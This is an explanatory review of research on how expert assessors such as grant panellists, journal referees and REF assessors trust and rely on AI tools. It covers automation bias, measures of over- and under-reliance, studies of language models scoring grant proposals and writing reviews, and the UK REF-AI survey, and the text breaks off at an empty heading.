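# Trust in AI tools among expert assessors: how expertise, familiarity and training shape reliance on AI output

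## What does it mean for an expert assessor to trust an AI tool?

Expert assessors give a professional judgement on a case, as grant reviewers, journal referees, members of research-assessment panels and clinicians reading scans do. Many of them now see an AI tool's assessment alongside the case itself. Researchers who study trust in such tools want to know how far assessors follow that assessment, whether they follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, and how much this depends on their knowledge of their subject and of AI. The field began with studies of autopilots and factory controls. Much of its best evidence has since come from medicine, and studies of panels, in which assessors reach a joint decision, are fewer and newer.

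A member of a funding panel might have two evenings to read forty proposals before a meeting. For each one, the funder's software might display a half-page summary, a score out of ten, a verdict of "fund" or "do not fund", and a paragraph of reasons. The software would run on a large language model (an AI system that generates text, like the one behind ChatGPT). Something similar has already happened in peer review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot in which the AI conference AAAI gave reviewers an AI-written review alongside the human ones for its 2026 meeting. The panel member can check some of the software's four outputs far better than others.

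The summary is the easiest for the assessor to check, because she can compare any sentence in it with the proposal. But this won't reveal omissions, such as a failed pilot study. To find those, she has to read the whole proposal, which the summary was meant to save her from doing.

A score of 6.8 gives an assessor almost nothing to check. She can compare it with her own score or a colleague's, but one score can't show her a bias that runs through all the tool's scores. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) reports an example. For each of eight research projects, three AI systems and a human each wrote a proposal. Human reviewers gave all four authors about the same average score, around 3.5, though the reviewers often disagreed with one another, so these averages are noisy. Two AI systems that scored the same proposals rated the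 AI-written ones about a point higher than the human-written ones.

An AI tool's funding recommendation depends on a cut-off as well as a score. The cut-off reflects the budget, the strictness of the call and how much risk the funder will accept, and the tool may have had no information on any of these. An assessor can check whether the recommendation fits the funder's published criteria, but the panel has to decide whether it is right.

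A narrative explanation is fluent text that a model writes to justify its recommendation. An assessor can check some of its claims. If it calls the sample too small, she can look up the sample size. But she can't establish that the sample size affected the recommendation, because the model generates its reasons as it generates any other text, and they need not show how the recommendation arose. According to the earlier experiments that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews, access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can raise trust even where the support behind them is weak.

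### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the usual definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and an assessor relies on a tool when she lets its output change or replace her own judgement. Trustworthiness is a property of the tool and depends on how well it does its job.

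Lee and See distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. They used a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and a person's confidence in their own ability can all affect whether trust leads to reliance. For example, one panel member might have little trust in the software but copy its scores because it is late and he has nine proposals left. Another might trust it but still read every proposal in full because the funder wants her own score first. Neither assessor's trust or reliance shows whether the software ranks proposals well.

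The same gap between trust and reliance appears in the laboratory. In *Automation*, a 1990s report for NASA, Skitka had 80 undergraduates use a simplified flight simulator and gave half of them a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended what to do. These students knew that their gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not. In six of the hundred events, the aid's directive contradicted the other instruments. The students followed it in 3.92 of the six on average, and only one student never did. Yet they estimated that the aid's directives had been correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. An estimate of 82% is hardly distrust, but the students still followed the aid over gauges they knew were more accurate.

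Trust still predicts what people do, but only loosely. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment in which people judged claims with an AI fact-checker, trust in the system correlated moderately with following its advice (r = 0.43) and accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. People who trusted it more also made less use of the underlying evidence (r = −0.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Although the second correlation is small, it may be the more worrying one for a panel, because reading the evidence is most of the job.

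Assessors' own reports of whether a tool influenced them are also inconclusive. Most reviewers who answered the AAAI survey said the AI reviews had not changed their evaluation of the paper. They may be right, but testing this would require comparing their judgements from before and after they read the AI review.

### How reliance goes wrong

Over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting output that is right when one's own judgement is wrong. A radiologist who correctly sees a fracture but deletes her finding because the tool reports "no fracture" has over-relied. If she had missed the fracture and dismissed a correct alert, she would have under-relied. Appropriate reliance means following the tool where it is right and overruling it where it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, stresses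 that this requires telling correct output from incorrect output. Someone who accepts every output of a very accurate system will make few mistakes, but she is only complying and will accept the system's errors too.

The distinction goes back to Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who sorted people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse meant over-reliance. Disuse meant neglecting a system that could have helped, which they attributed mostly to false alarms. Abuse meant that designers and managers automated a function without due regard for how people would then perform, leaving them whatever work remained. A funder would arguably be doing this if it bought scoring software to halve its reviewers' hours and then counted on those reviewers to catch the software's errors.

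Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. They attribute two failures partly to poor calibration. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See also wanted trust to have resolution, so that a large difference in capability makes a large difference in trust, and specificity, so that trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time. I think panels will find specificity hardest, because software that summarises a methods section faithfully may be useless at judging whether an idea is new, and a single level of trust will be wrong for one of those tasks.

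Lee and See listed three sources of well-matched trust: how a system has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it for. A panel member using new software will often know only the third, and only from the supplier's description.

Automation bias is a tendency to favour an automated aid over other evidence, which leads people to adopt the aid's errors. It produces errors of commission, where people act on a wrong directive, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. The students in Skitka's study made both kinds. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid failed to flag, against 0.18 for students who had no aid and so kept watching. Over the whole session, though, the group with the aid did better, with about 89% of responses correct against 84%. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a similar trade-off in a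 medical task. Correct alerts from prescribing software cut errors by 58.8%, incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%, and when the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than people working without it.

On a panel, a commission error might be a reviewer repeating an AI verdict of "weak methodology" when the methods section is sound. An omission error would be missing an ethical problem because the AI summary lists none and nobody checks. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that automation bias gets worse under time pressure and heavy workload, which are also the conditions that lead institutions to buy such tools.

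Alberdi and colleagues (2009) objected that the word "over-reliance" implies that the person relied too much on the machine, when several mechanisms can lead to the same error. The assessor may have been looking elsewhere, or may have weighed the evidence honestly and got it wrong. Alberdi and colleagues also warned that training, a favourite remedy, does not address all of these causes. I think they are right, and that it is safer to read the word as a name for what happened without assuming why.

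Algorithm aversion is likewise distinct from under-reliance. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term for a preference for human judgement over an algorithm, often after seeing the algorithm err. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* that this preference can cause under-reliance. But a reviewer who overrules a bad algorithm because they dislike algorithms has done the right thing by luck.

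### Three things that go by the name of experience

The claim that experienced reviewers are less easily misled could refer to subject expertise, AI familiarity or AI literacy training. A hydrologist with thirty years in the field and no interest in chatbots has subject expertise. Her postdoc, who uses an AI assistant every day, has AI familiarity. A programme officer who took a half-day course on what AI tools can do, how they fail and how to check them has had AI literacy training. A person can have any one of these without the others.

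Expertise, familiarity and training need not affect reliance on AI in the same way. Subject expertise seems to make assessors rely more on their own judgement. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that experts tend to discount even superior recommendations, while novices follow poor ones. This would protect experts from bad advice but also lead them to reject some good advice. However, in a mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions still swayed experienced radiologists, though less than inexperienced ones.

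Familiarity with automation appears to increase trust in it and reliance on it. Lee and See cite a 1996 study by Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. Because pilots also know more about flying, the comparison can't separate the effect of experience with automation from that of experience with flying. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), writing about readers of AI-written text in *LLM or Human?*, report from earlier research that people with more exposure to AI often trust it more, while those with deeper technical knowledge may be more cautious.

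Knowing more about AI doesn't necessarily make people rely on it less. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), where a chatbot's advice ran against expert opinion, participants with higher AI literacy were somewhat more likely to side with the chatbot (a standardised effect of 0.18). This finding concerns literacy that participants already had, so it may not apply to training. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that complacency, the habit of monitoring automation poorly, occurs in experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

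Another difficulty is that the participants were lay people or crowd workers in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Much of what researchers say about reliance in general is therefore based on people with no professional knowledge of the case in front of them.

### "Is there a fracture?" and "Is this proposal good?"

Researchers can measure over-reliance on AI in fracture diagnosis with a planted-error trial, in which they deliberately make some of the AI's outputs wrong and count who accepts them. This works because a later scan or a second reader can usually establish whether a bone is broken. Funding decisions have no comparable check, since competent reviewers disagree about which proposals deserve money and rejected projects often never happen. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that over-reliance becomes harder to detect where there is no clear benchmark for a correct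 answer. One could go further and say that over-reliance, in the strict sense, cannot be established at all unless someone can show that the AI's verdict was wrong.

Over-reliance can still be identified in much of assessment, because many of the smaller questions have definite answers, such as whether the budget exceeds the cap or whether a summary gives the correct sample size. A reviewer who repeats a false statement about the sample size has over-relied, whatever the merits of the proposal. Findings from medicine apply best to these questions. For the overall verdict they are more of an analogy, and it is unclear even whether panels would rely on AI more or less than radiologists do. Earlier studies that *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites suggest that people may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks, which would make panels warier than radiologists. But they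 also suggest that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely once they agree with its conclusion.

The missing answer also deprives assessors of a way to learn. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of puzzles with a chatbot set up to argue always for the right answer, always for the wrong one, or for each half the time. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. These were short conversations about physics and probability, and the participants were not professional assessors, so I would not apply the percentages to a funding panel. But panels also lack feedback, since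 they may hear only years later what became of the projects they funded and hear next to nothing about the ones they turned down.

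## How can you tell whether an assessor relies on an AI too much or too little?

To measure reliance, a researcher records an assessor's judgment of a case before she sees the AI's output, the output itself, and her final decision. Comparing the three shows how much the AI changed her judgment. Whether it changed too much or too little depends on the right answer, if the case has one.

### How far did the score move?

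For numerical scores, the standard measure is weight of advice. It is the fraction of the gap between the assessor's first score and the AI's score that she closes in her final score:

weight of advice = (final score − first score) ÷ (AI score − first score)

Suppose a reviewer gives a proposal 4 out of 10, sees that the AI gave it 8, and settles on 5. She has moved one point out of a possible four, so her weight of advice is 0.25. A reviewer who ignores the AI has a weight of 0, one who adopts its score has a weight of 1, and one who moves away from it has a negative weight. (Anyone who looks the formula up in Raees and Papangelis should know that their appendix has the fraction upside down, which would turn 0.25 into 4.)

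The measure is undefined when the first score and the AI's score are the same, and small changes can produce extreme weights when the two are close. A reviewer who goes from 4 to 5 after seeing an AI score of 4.5 has a weight of 2, although she moved only one point. Averages can also hide differences between reviewers. A panel whose members all move halfway towards the AI's score has an average weight of 0.5, and so does a panel in which half the members copy the AI and half ignore it.

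Whether a weight of 0.25 on the AI's score is too much or too little depends on how accurate the reviewer and the AI are. Assuming that their errors are independent and that neither scores systematically too high or too low, the most accurate weighted average gives the AI a weight of V₁ ÷ (V₁ + V₂), where V₁ is the variance (the average squared size) of the reviewer's errors and V₂ is the variance of the AI's. If the two are equally accurate, the reviewer should move halfway to the AI's score. A weight of 0.25 would be right if the AI's error variance were three times the reviewer's. A funder can't calculate either variance without knowing the right scores, and both assumptions are doubtful for language models, as the grant studies below show.

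### Counting good switches and bad ones

When the judgement is pass or fail, a researcher can count how often the assessor changes her mind in the right direction. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates for this, and about half of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use them. Relative AI reliance measures how often an assessor who was wrong switches to right advice:

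relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where only the AI was right

Relative self-reliance measures how often an assessor who was right resists wrong advice:

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where only the assessor was right

An assessor who judges 100 cases might get 70 right on her own, while the AI gets 80 right. Both are right in 60 cases and both are wrong in 10. In 20 cases only the AI is right, and in 10 only the assessor is. After seeing the AI's verdicts, she switches in 12 of the 20, so her relative AI reliance is 60%. She keeps her own verdict in 6 of the 10, so her relative self-reliance is also 60%. If she also keeps her verdict whenever the AI agrees with it, she finishes with 60 + 12 + 6 = 78 right answers.

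With the AI's advice, she got 78 of the 100 cases right, which is better than the 70 she would have got alone but worse than the 80 she would have got by copying the AI. Compared with copying it, she lost eight cases by rejecting right advice and gained six by rejecting wrong advice. She relied on the AI too little in some cases and too much in others. If she had always known whether to believe the AI or herself, she would have got 90, missing only the ten cases that both got wrong.

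Telling this assessor to trust the AI more would help a little, since the AI is right more often than she is. But deferring every time would only get her to 80. To score higher, she has to get better at telling when the AI is right in the 30 disputed cases. If she had switched in 15 of the 20 cases where the AI was right and kept her own answer in 6 of the 10 where she was right, she would have scored 81.

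Researchers need to report both how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that some remedies, such as cognitive forcing, reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Cognitive forcing means making people think about a case before they can take the advice. A trial that counted only the wrong advice people accepted would make such a remedy look successful.

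### Why agreement with the AI proves little

In the example, the assessor's final verdicts match the AI's in 86 of the 100 cases. This overstates how much she deferred to it, because she would have matched it in 70 of those cases without seeing its output. The AI changed her verdict in the other 16, and 12 of those changes were for the better.

Two other assessors could have the same figures for agreement and switching. One switches in 16 of the 20 cases where only the AI is right, never gives up a right answer, and finishes with 86 right. The other switches in only six of those 20 cases and also in all ten cases where she is right and the AI is wrong. She finishes with 66 right, fewer than she would have got alone. A funder whose software logged only how often reviewers agreed with the AI or changed a score after seeing it couldn't tell these two people apart.

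Even a published "over-reliance rate" needs some care to interpret, because researchers calculate it with different denominators. All the figures below describe the assessor who finished with 78.

| What the researcher counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final verdicts that match the AI's | 86 of 100 cases | 86% |
| Switches to the AI's verdict when the two disagree | 16 of 30 | 53% |
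| Wrong AI verdicts that the assessor ends up sharing | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Right answers given up, out of those only she had | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Right answers given up, out of all disagreements | 4 of 30 | 13% |

Each of the last three rows is called over-reliance somewhere in the literature. The 70% includes ten cases in which she had already made the mistake and the AI then agreed with her. Schemmer and colleagues leave these cases out because there was no disagreement for her to resolve. This seems fair for measuring whether the AI changed her verdict. But the AI's agreement may also have stopped her from taking a second look, and neither of the two rates would show that.

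A deeper problem is that all these measures judge a decision by its outcome, and so does the usual definition of appropriate reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that the literature has not defined the term well. When the assessor decides, she doesn't know whether the AI is right. If she can't tell good advice from bad in the 30 disputed cases, her best policy is to follow the AI in all of them and get 80 answers right. She will then give up ten right answers of her own, and her relative self-reliance will be zero, although she has acted sensibly. A poor rate can therefore come from a careless assessor or from a careful one who had nothing to check the AI against. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know what information the assessor had and whether she used it.

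### Judging first, or seeing the AI from the start

Weight of advice and Schemmer's two rates both need a first judgement. Researchers get one by asking the participant to decide alone, then showing the AI's output, then asking for a final decision. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did this. Four showed the AI's output from the start, and some of those four used both designs.

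If participants see the output from the start, the researcher has to compare them with a separate group who work without it. With the numbers above, the unaided group would get 60 of the 80 cases right where the AI is right, and the aided group 72. Where the AI is wrong, the unaided group would get 10 of 20 right and the aided group 6. Right advice therefore added 12 correct answers and wrong advice removed 4. These are net figures, so if wrong advice misled some participants but prompted others to look harder and find the right answer, the two effects would partly cancel out.

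Asking participants to judge a case before they see the AI's answer gives cleaner data, but it may also change how they respond to that answer. They have already thought about the case and may want to defend their first judgment. A grant reviewer who finds an AI summary on the first page of a file has not yet thought about the case and has no judgment to defend. These experiments may therefore understate how much the summary would influence her. They are a better guide to what happens when a funder asks for the reviewer's own score before showing the AI's.

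### Planted errors

A good tool's errors are hard to study because they are rare. An assessor who sees 40 cases with a tool that is right 95% of the time will meet about two errors, too few to show much about how she handles them. In a planted-error trial, researchers choose cases with an established answer, prepare a right and a wrong output for each, and randomly assign one version to each participant.

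Researchers assign the errors at random because tools tend to go wrong on difficult cases, where the assessor might have gone wrong anyway. If the same X-ray comes with a correct report for half the participants and an incorrect one for the other half, its difficulty is the same for both groups, so the report must explain any difference between them. Several trials with physicians have used planted errors, and Skitka's flight simulator experiment was an early study with a related design.

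The results depend on how obvious and how frequent the researchers' planted errors are. Crude errors are easy to catch, and people who catch a few may become warier of everything the tool produces. If a quarter of the output is wrong, participants may learn within the hour to distrust a tool they would have trusted if one output in fifty were wrong. Seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated AI, and the reviewers caution that people may behave differently with a real system.

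Planted errors are most useful when researchers report results separately for trials with right and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how to present AI advice, adding explanations raised the overall measure of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overall score rose even though participants got no better at catching the AI's errors and still accepted most of its wrong advice.

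A version of this design could work even for proposals, which have no established answer. A funder could show a randomly chosen half of a proposal's reviewers an AI score of 8 and the other half a score of 4. These scores would contain no information about the proposal, so if the first group's final scores were higher, the difference would be over-reliance, whatever the proposal's quality. The funder would have to do this in a mock competition so that the made-up scores didn't affect real grants.

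### Expert scores as a stand-in for the right answer

That experiment would measure how easily an AI score sways reviewers, but not how much attention a genuine score deserves. To judge that, researchers usually compare the AI with human experts, who are themselves an inconsistent standard. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two committees independently reviewed about a tenth of the submissions. In both 2014 and 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

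Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison for grants in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*. They had six language models score 2,267 applications to two British public funders, the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). They measured agreement with Spearman's rho, which is 1 when two judges rank the proposals in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored each application ten times, and the researchers averaged the scores.

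The model's ranking had a mean correlation of 0.14 with the rankings of individual panel members, while panel members had a mean correlation of 0.38 with one another. At the earlier stage, where outside reviewers score single applications, the model's correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, and the reviewers' correlation with one another was 0.24. At this stage, the model agreed with a reviewer nearly as much as another reviewer did, but mainly because reviewers agree so little.

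Thelwall and colleagues also estimated how often someone using the model's scores would pick the better of two proposals. If the average human score is right, they would do so between 57% and 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These figures give a panel member little reason to move her score towards the model's. A funder might have better reason to use the model's score as one more weak opinion at the first stage, which is among the uses the researchers suggest.

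The model's correlation with a single reviewer was 0.19, lower than the 0.24 between individual reviewers. A supplier could make the model sound better by comparing that 0.24 with its correlation with the average reviewer score, which was 0.26. That comparison is unfair because an average of several reviewers is less noisy than a single reviewer and so easier to agree with.

The AI's scores are less useful than its ranking. On the first EPSRC call, human reviewers gave an average of 4.37 on a six-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.82. Gemma's average was 4.70 and its standard deviation only 0.29, so it gave nearly every proposal about the same fairly high mark. A reviewer who moved her scores a quarter of the way towards Gemma's would raise most of her low scores and shrink the gaps between all of them by roughly a quarter, while learning almost nothing about the proposals. The best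 weight given above assumes that the AI doesn't score systematically high or low, which isn't true here.

Some features of the study probably made the model look worse than it needed to. It saw only two sections of each application, on the vision and the approach, although the criteria also covered the team, the ethics and the budget. The funder required software that could run offline, which ruled out the large commercial models. The panel members had read the outside reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, so their agreement with one another, 0.38, may be higher than it would have been if they had scored independently.

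In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) had several models score 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. The models' scores had a mean correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores. For the 26 applications that two panels had scored, the panels' scores had a correlation of 0.62 with each other, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly lie between 0.32 and 0.81.

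The models did about as well from the title and summary as from the full text, and the highest correlation, 0.33, came from titles and summaries alone. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the scores are pattern-based guesses and not evaluations in any meaningful sense. An assessor who treats such a score as a second reading of the methods section is therefore relying on an evaluation that didn't happen. Sandström and Thelwall still see a possible role for the scores in sorting applications or breaking ties, where a modest correlation is better than choosing at random.

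The applications are over thirty years old, and one of the tested models translated the Swedish ones into English, although a native speaker checked the translations. Wennerås and Wold found in 1997 that, in these same expert scores, women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable marks. A model that agreed perfectly with the experts would have reproduced their bias and still succeeded by the study's measure.

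The same problem arises however many experts set the benchmark. According to the peer-review newsletter Scalene (2026), summarising a report in *Science*, the funding body UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) ran a contest to find the best automatic measure of a paper's novelty. The winner was the method that came closest to the judgements of 41,600 researchers on 37,480 papers. With so many judges, individual quirks average out, but a blind spot that a whole field shares does not, so a tool that recognised an original paper before its field did would have lost marks.

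### Planting faults in the proposals

Another approach avoids overall grades. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) damaged six real EPSRC proposals in 42 different ways, for example by inflating a budget, removing a key member of staff or deleting the explanation of an acronym, and checked whether an AI review complained about the damage. This resembles a planted-error trial, except that the fault is in the proposal and the AI is being tested. Nobody has to judge how good the proposal is, only whether the review mentions a known fault.

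The AI reviews caught 21.2% of the planted faults. Thorne and colleagues tested three set-ups of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. Reviewing the proposal section by section worked best, with a detection score of 0.29 out of 1. Reviewing it in one go scored 0.17, as did a "council" of five AI personas, such as a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic, who reviewed the proposal and then ranked one another's reviews. The reviews rarely caught faults of clarity (a score of 0.06), and none mentioned that the explanations of acronyms were missing. Thorne and colleagues think the model infers what unclear text means instead of flagging it.

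They also scored the same proposals repeatedly. In the section-by-section set-up, about half of the variation in scores reflected real differences between versions of the proposals. In the other two set-ups, the share was 14% and 11%, and most of the rest was noise from one run to the next. A reviewer using software like this should give little weight to a single score. She also shouldn't assume the budget is sound because the review lists no problem with it, since the software didn't flag most of the planted faults.

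It is unclear how far these figures apply to other tools. The six proposals came from computer scientists at one university, and Thorne and colleagues tested one small model. They planted the alignment faults, which the AI caught most often, in the funder's call document rather than the proposals. They also didn't measure how many of the 42 faults human reviewers would have caught, so the 21% can't be compared with a human rate. Better systems may catch more. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* describes a similar test with errors planted in published papers. The AAAI conference's purpose-built system, which worked in several stages and could run code and search the web, caught significantly more of these errors than the underlying model alone.

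### Asking experts to grade the reviews

Many of the criticisms behind a verdict such as "fund" are either right or wrong, even though the verdict itself may have no right answer. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours grading 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' referees and from three AI models. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the evidence for it was sufficient.

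GPT-5.2 was the best of the three models, and 60.0% of its criticisms passed all three tests, compared with 48.2% for the human referee whom the scientists rated highest on each paper. Fewer of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct (86.2% compared with 92.3%), but the correct ones tended to be more important, which made up for the extra mistakes. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised a point that no human referee had, and 82% of those were correct.

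This is much better evidence for relying on AI than the grant scores are, but it supports using AI criticisms only after checking them. A referee who checks each one against the paper will pick up some good points she had missed, but if she pastes them into her report unchecked, about one in seven will be wrong or unclear. Using several AI reviewers doesn't do much to filter these out. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper, 21% of the pairs from two AI models made the same point, against 3% of the pairs from two humans. So three AI reviews that raise the same objection give an editor less confirmation than three human referees would.

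The scientists' grades were not very consistent. When two scientists graded the same criticism, they disagreed about its correctness 14% of the time, about as often as the scientists found GPT-5.2 wrong, and about its importance 40% of the time. The comparison may also favour the AI, because the models could make at most five criticisms per paper. The human reviews contained nearly nine on average, including minor points, which lower the share that passes all three tests. All the papers were finished and eventually published, so the study doesn't show how the models would judge research proposals.

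According to Times Higher Education, Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard took 134 reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to review drafts, and had Anthropic's Claude Opus write a matching review for each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, acting as the judge, preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former editors of leading journals compared ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. The human reviewers were well paid, which makes them a tougher comparison than the usual unpaid referee. King had expected the study to justify human reviewing.

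If the result holds, a journal editor would have good grounds to read the AI review first. But the editors saw only ten pairs, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed. The unanimous result for all 134 pairs came from another language model, and AI judges may favor AI writing, as they did when scoring the physics proposals. The comparison also measures which review people prefer. An editor can find a review thorough and well argued without checking whether its criticisms are true, and Kim and colleagues found that the models were weakest at making true criticisms.

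Favourable opinions of AI reviews date back to at least 2023. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) describes a pilot from that year in which ten people rated reviews by GPT-4, a model far weaker than today's, as helpful as human ones on average. In the AAAI survey, which received 5,834 responses, respondents rated AI reviews higher than human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy.

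King and Worthington also worry that AI reviews could push papers, and science as a whole, towards the same conventional conclusions. A judge who compares two reviews of one paper can't see this happening, because it would show up only as the same few objections recurring across hundreds of reviews.

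## Do research panels use AI tools, and what do their members think of them?

Some British universities use AI tools to judge their own research, and many journal referees use them to review papers. In 2026 a British funding network let an AI tool reject applications. It is less clear how many panel members use such tools, because researchers have mostly questioned people outside the panels, such as the staff who prepare universities' submissions and referees who work alone for journals.

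### The REF-AI study

The main British evidence concerns the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national exercise in which panels of academics grade universities' research. The grades influence how universities share about £2 billion of public money a year. The 2021 exercise cost about £471 million, and universities are now preparing for the next one, REF 2029. *REF-AI. Exploring the potential of generative AI for REF2029*, published in December 2025 by Richard Watermeyer of the University of Bristol and three co-authors, examines what generative AI might do in the exercise. Research England, a public funder, paid for the study.

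The Academy of Social Sciences' *Has generative AI already transformed research assessment* summarises a talk in which Watermeyer described the method. Between June and September 2025, the researchers visited 16 universities and held focus groups with more than 200 senior academics and professional services staff (administrators and research managers) responsible for the REF at their institutions. They also interviewed 32 pro-vice-chancellors and REF leads, and about 400 people answered a national online survey.

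Most of the survey's respondents opposed AI at every stage of the REF. According to Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029* (2025), two-thirds strongly disagreed that universities should use it in their internal assessment of research outputs (mostly publications), and three-quarters strongly disagreed that REF panels should use it to assess those outputs. Panels also grade impact case studies, in which universities describe their research's effects on the wider world, and 86% of respondents disagreed with AI supporting that work.

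The 86% is probably on a different scale from the other figures. The University of Bristol's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector* gives 75% as the highest share strongly opposed to any use, so the 86% must include people who disagreed less strongly. Support was highest, at 23%, for universities using AI to help develop their case studies. Respondents seem to have objected less to AI helping to write about research than to AI helping to grade it.

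The respondents were university staff giving their opinion of what panels should do, and few of them may ever have sat on one. An online survey on a contested subject also tends to attract people with strong views. The 75% is good evidence that opposition is widespread, but a poor estimate of the share of all British academics who hold that view, and an even poorer estimate of the share of panel members who do.

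Watermeyer said that opposition came chiefly from the arts, humanities and social sciences and from people who did not use AI. Professional services staff tended to be much more enthusiastic, and senior managers were generally more supportive than other academics. One pro-vice-chancellor complained of "moral panic". Others wondered whether universities were in an AI bubble, or said that they did not yet trust the tools enough to move away from conventional ones.

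A survey taken at one moment can't show why users and non-users differ in their trust of AI. People may lose their distrust when they try it, or people who distrust it may never try it. If humanities scholars use AI less than engineers do, that may also explain some of the difference in trust between disciplines.

Accounts of the study also seem to conflict over which universities favoured AI. Watermeyer said that opposition was strongest among academics in the Russell Group, an association of large research universities, and that staff at post-92 universities (mostly former polytechnics, with less money for the REF) were more enthusiastic. Gadd and Parsons, in *Before we automate REF there are three issues*, read the report as showing that larger, richer universities were more open to AI. Both accounts can be true, because a rich university can afford to build an AI tool for the REF even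 if most of its academics dislike the idea.

Gadd and Parsons, who work on research policy at Loughborough University, also point out that half the interviewees came from Russell Group universities, which make up about 15% of the institutions that submit to the REF. According to the report, experiments with AI depend mainly on an institution's resources, so the interviews may make such experiments look more common across the sector than they are. This wouldn't affect the survey percentages, which came from a separate group.

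### Quiet use

The researchers found universities using AI for the REF despite this opposition. Watermeyer said people were using the tools "widely – if currently, quietly". Some universities used them to gather evidence of impact or draft case studies. Others used AI to review and score research, and a few had built their own software for the purpose. In *Pause for REFlection*, a blog post that preceded the report, Watermeyer, Crick and Phipps wrote that in many settings staff used AI "tacitly and tentatively".

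Jisc, the digital agency for British universities, co-authored the report. In *Generative AI and the REF*, Earney, Jisc's managing director for higher education and research, wrote that most universities had no formal guidance and that many staff did not know how much AI their own institution was using to prepare. Respondents may therefore have opposed a practice without knowing that their colleagues had already adopted it.

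Some of this work is itself expert assessment, because a university usually asks its own academics to grade their colleagues' papers before it chooses which ones to submit. An academic who sees an AI score while grading is in much the same position as a panel member. She may have less at stake, because a panel will grade the paper again if the university submits it, but no panel will correct her mistake if a wrongly low grade keeps the paper out.

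The REF 2029 panels have yet to grade anything, so the study has no evidence of their AI use, only predictions about what others will do from people who know the REF well. Participants thought it highly likely that panel members would use AI in 2029, and Watermeyer and colleagues reported that some regarded this as a fait accompli. Participants also expected staff to go on using AI covertly if their institutions discouraged it.

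The report recommends that REF assessments include a "human verification step" to confirm that the final judgements rest on academic expertise. Gadd and Parsons think this sensible on the surface but worry about its effects over decades. They argue that panels under time pressure already rely on shortcuts, and that AI may lead members to read closely even less often. By the 2030s or 2040s, they say, it might be hard to find experts able to verify an AI's assessment. They offer no data from research panels to support this, and testing it would take many years.

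A more immediate problem is that the recommendation relies on assessors noticing when the AI grade they start from is wrong. The students in Skitka's study had accurate gauges in front of them but mostly followed the faulty aid.

### What journal referees report

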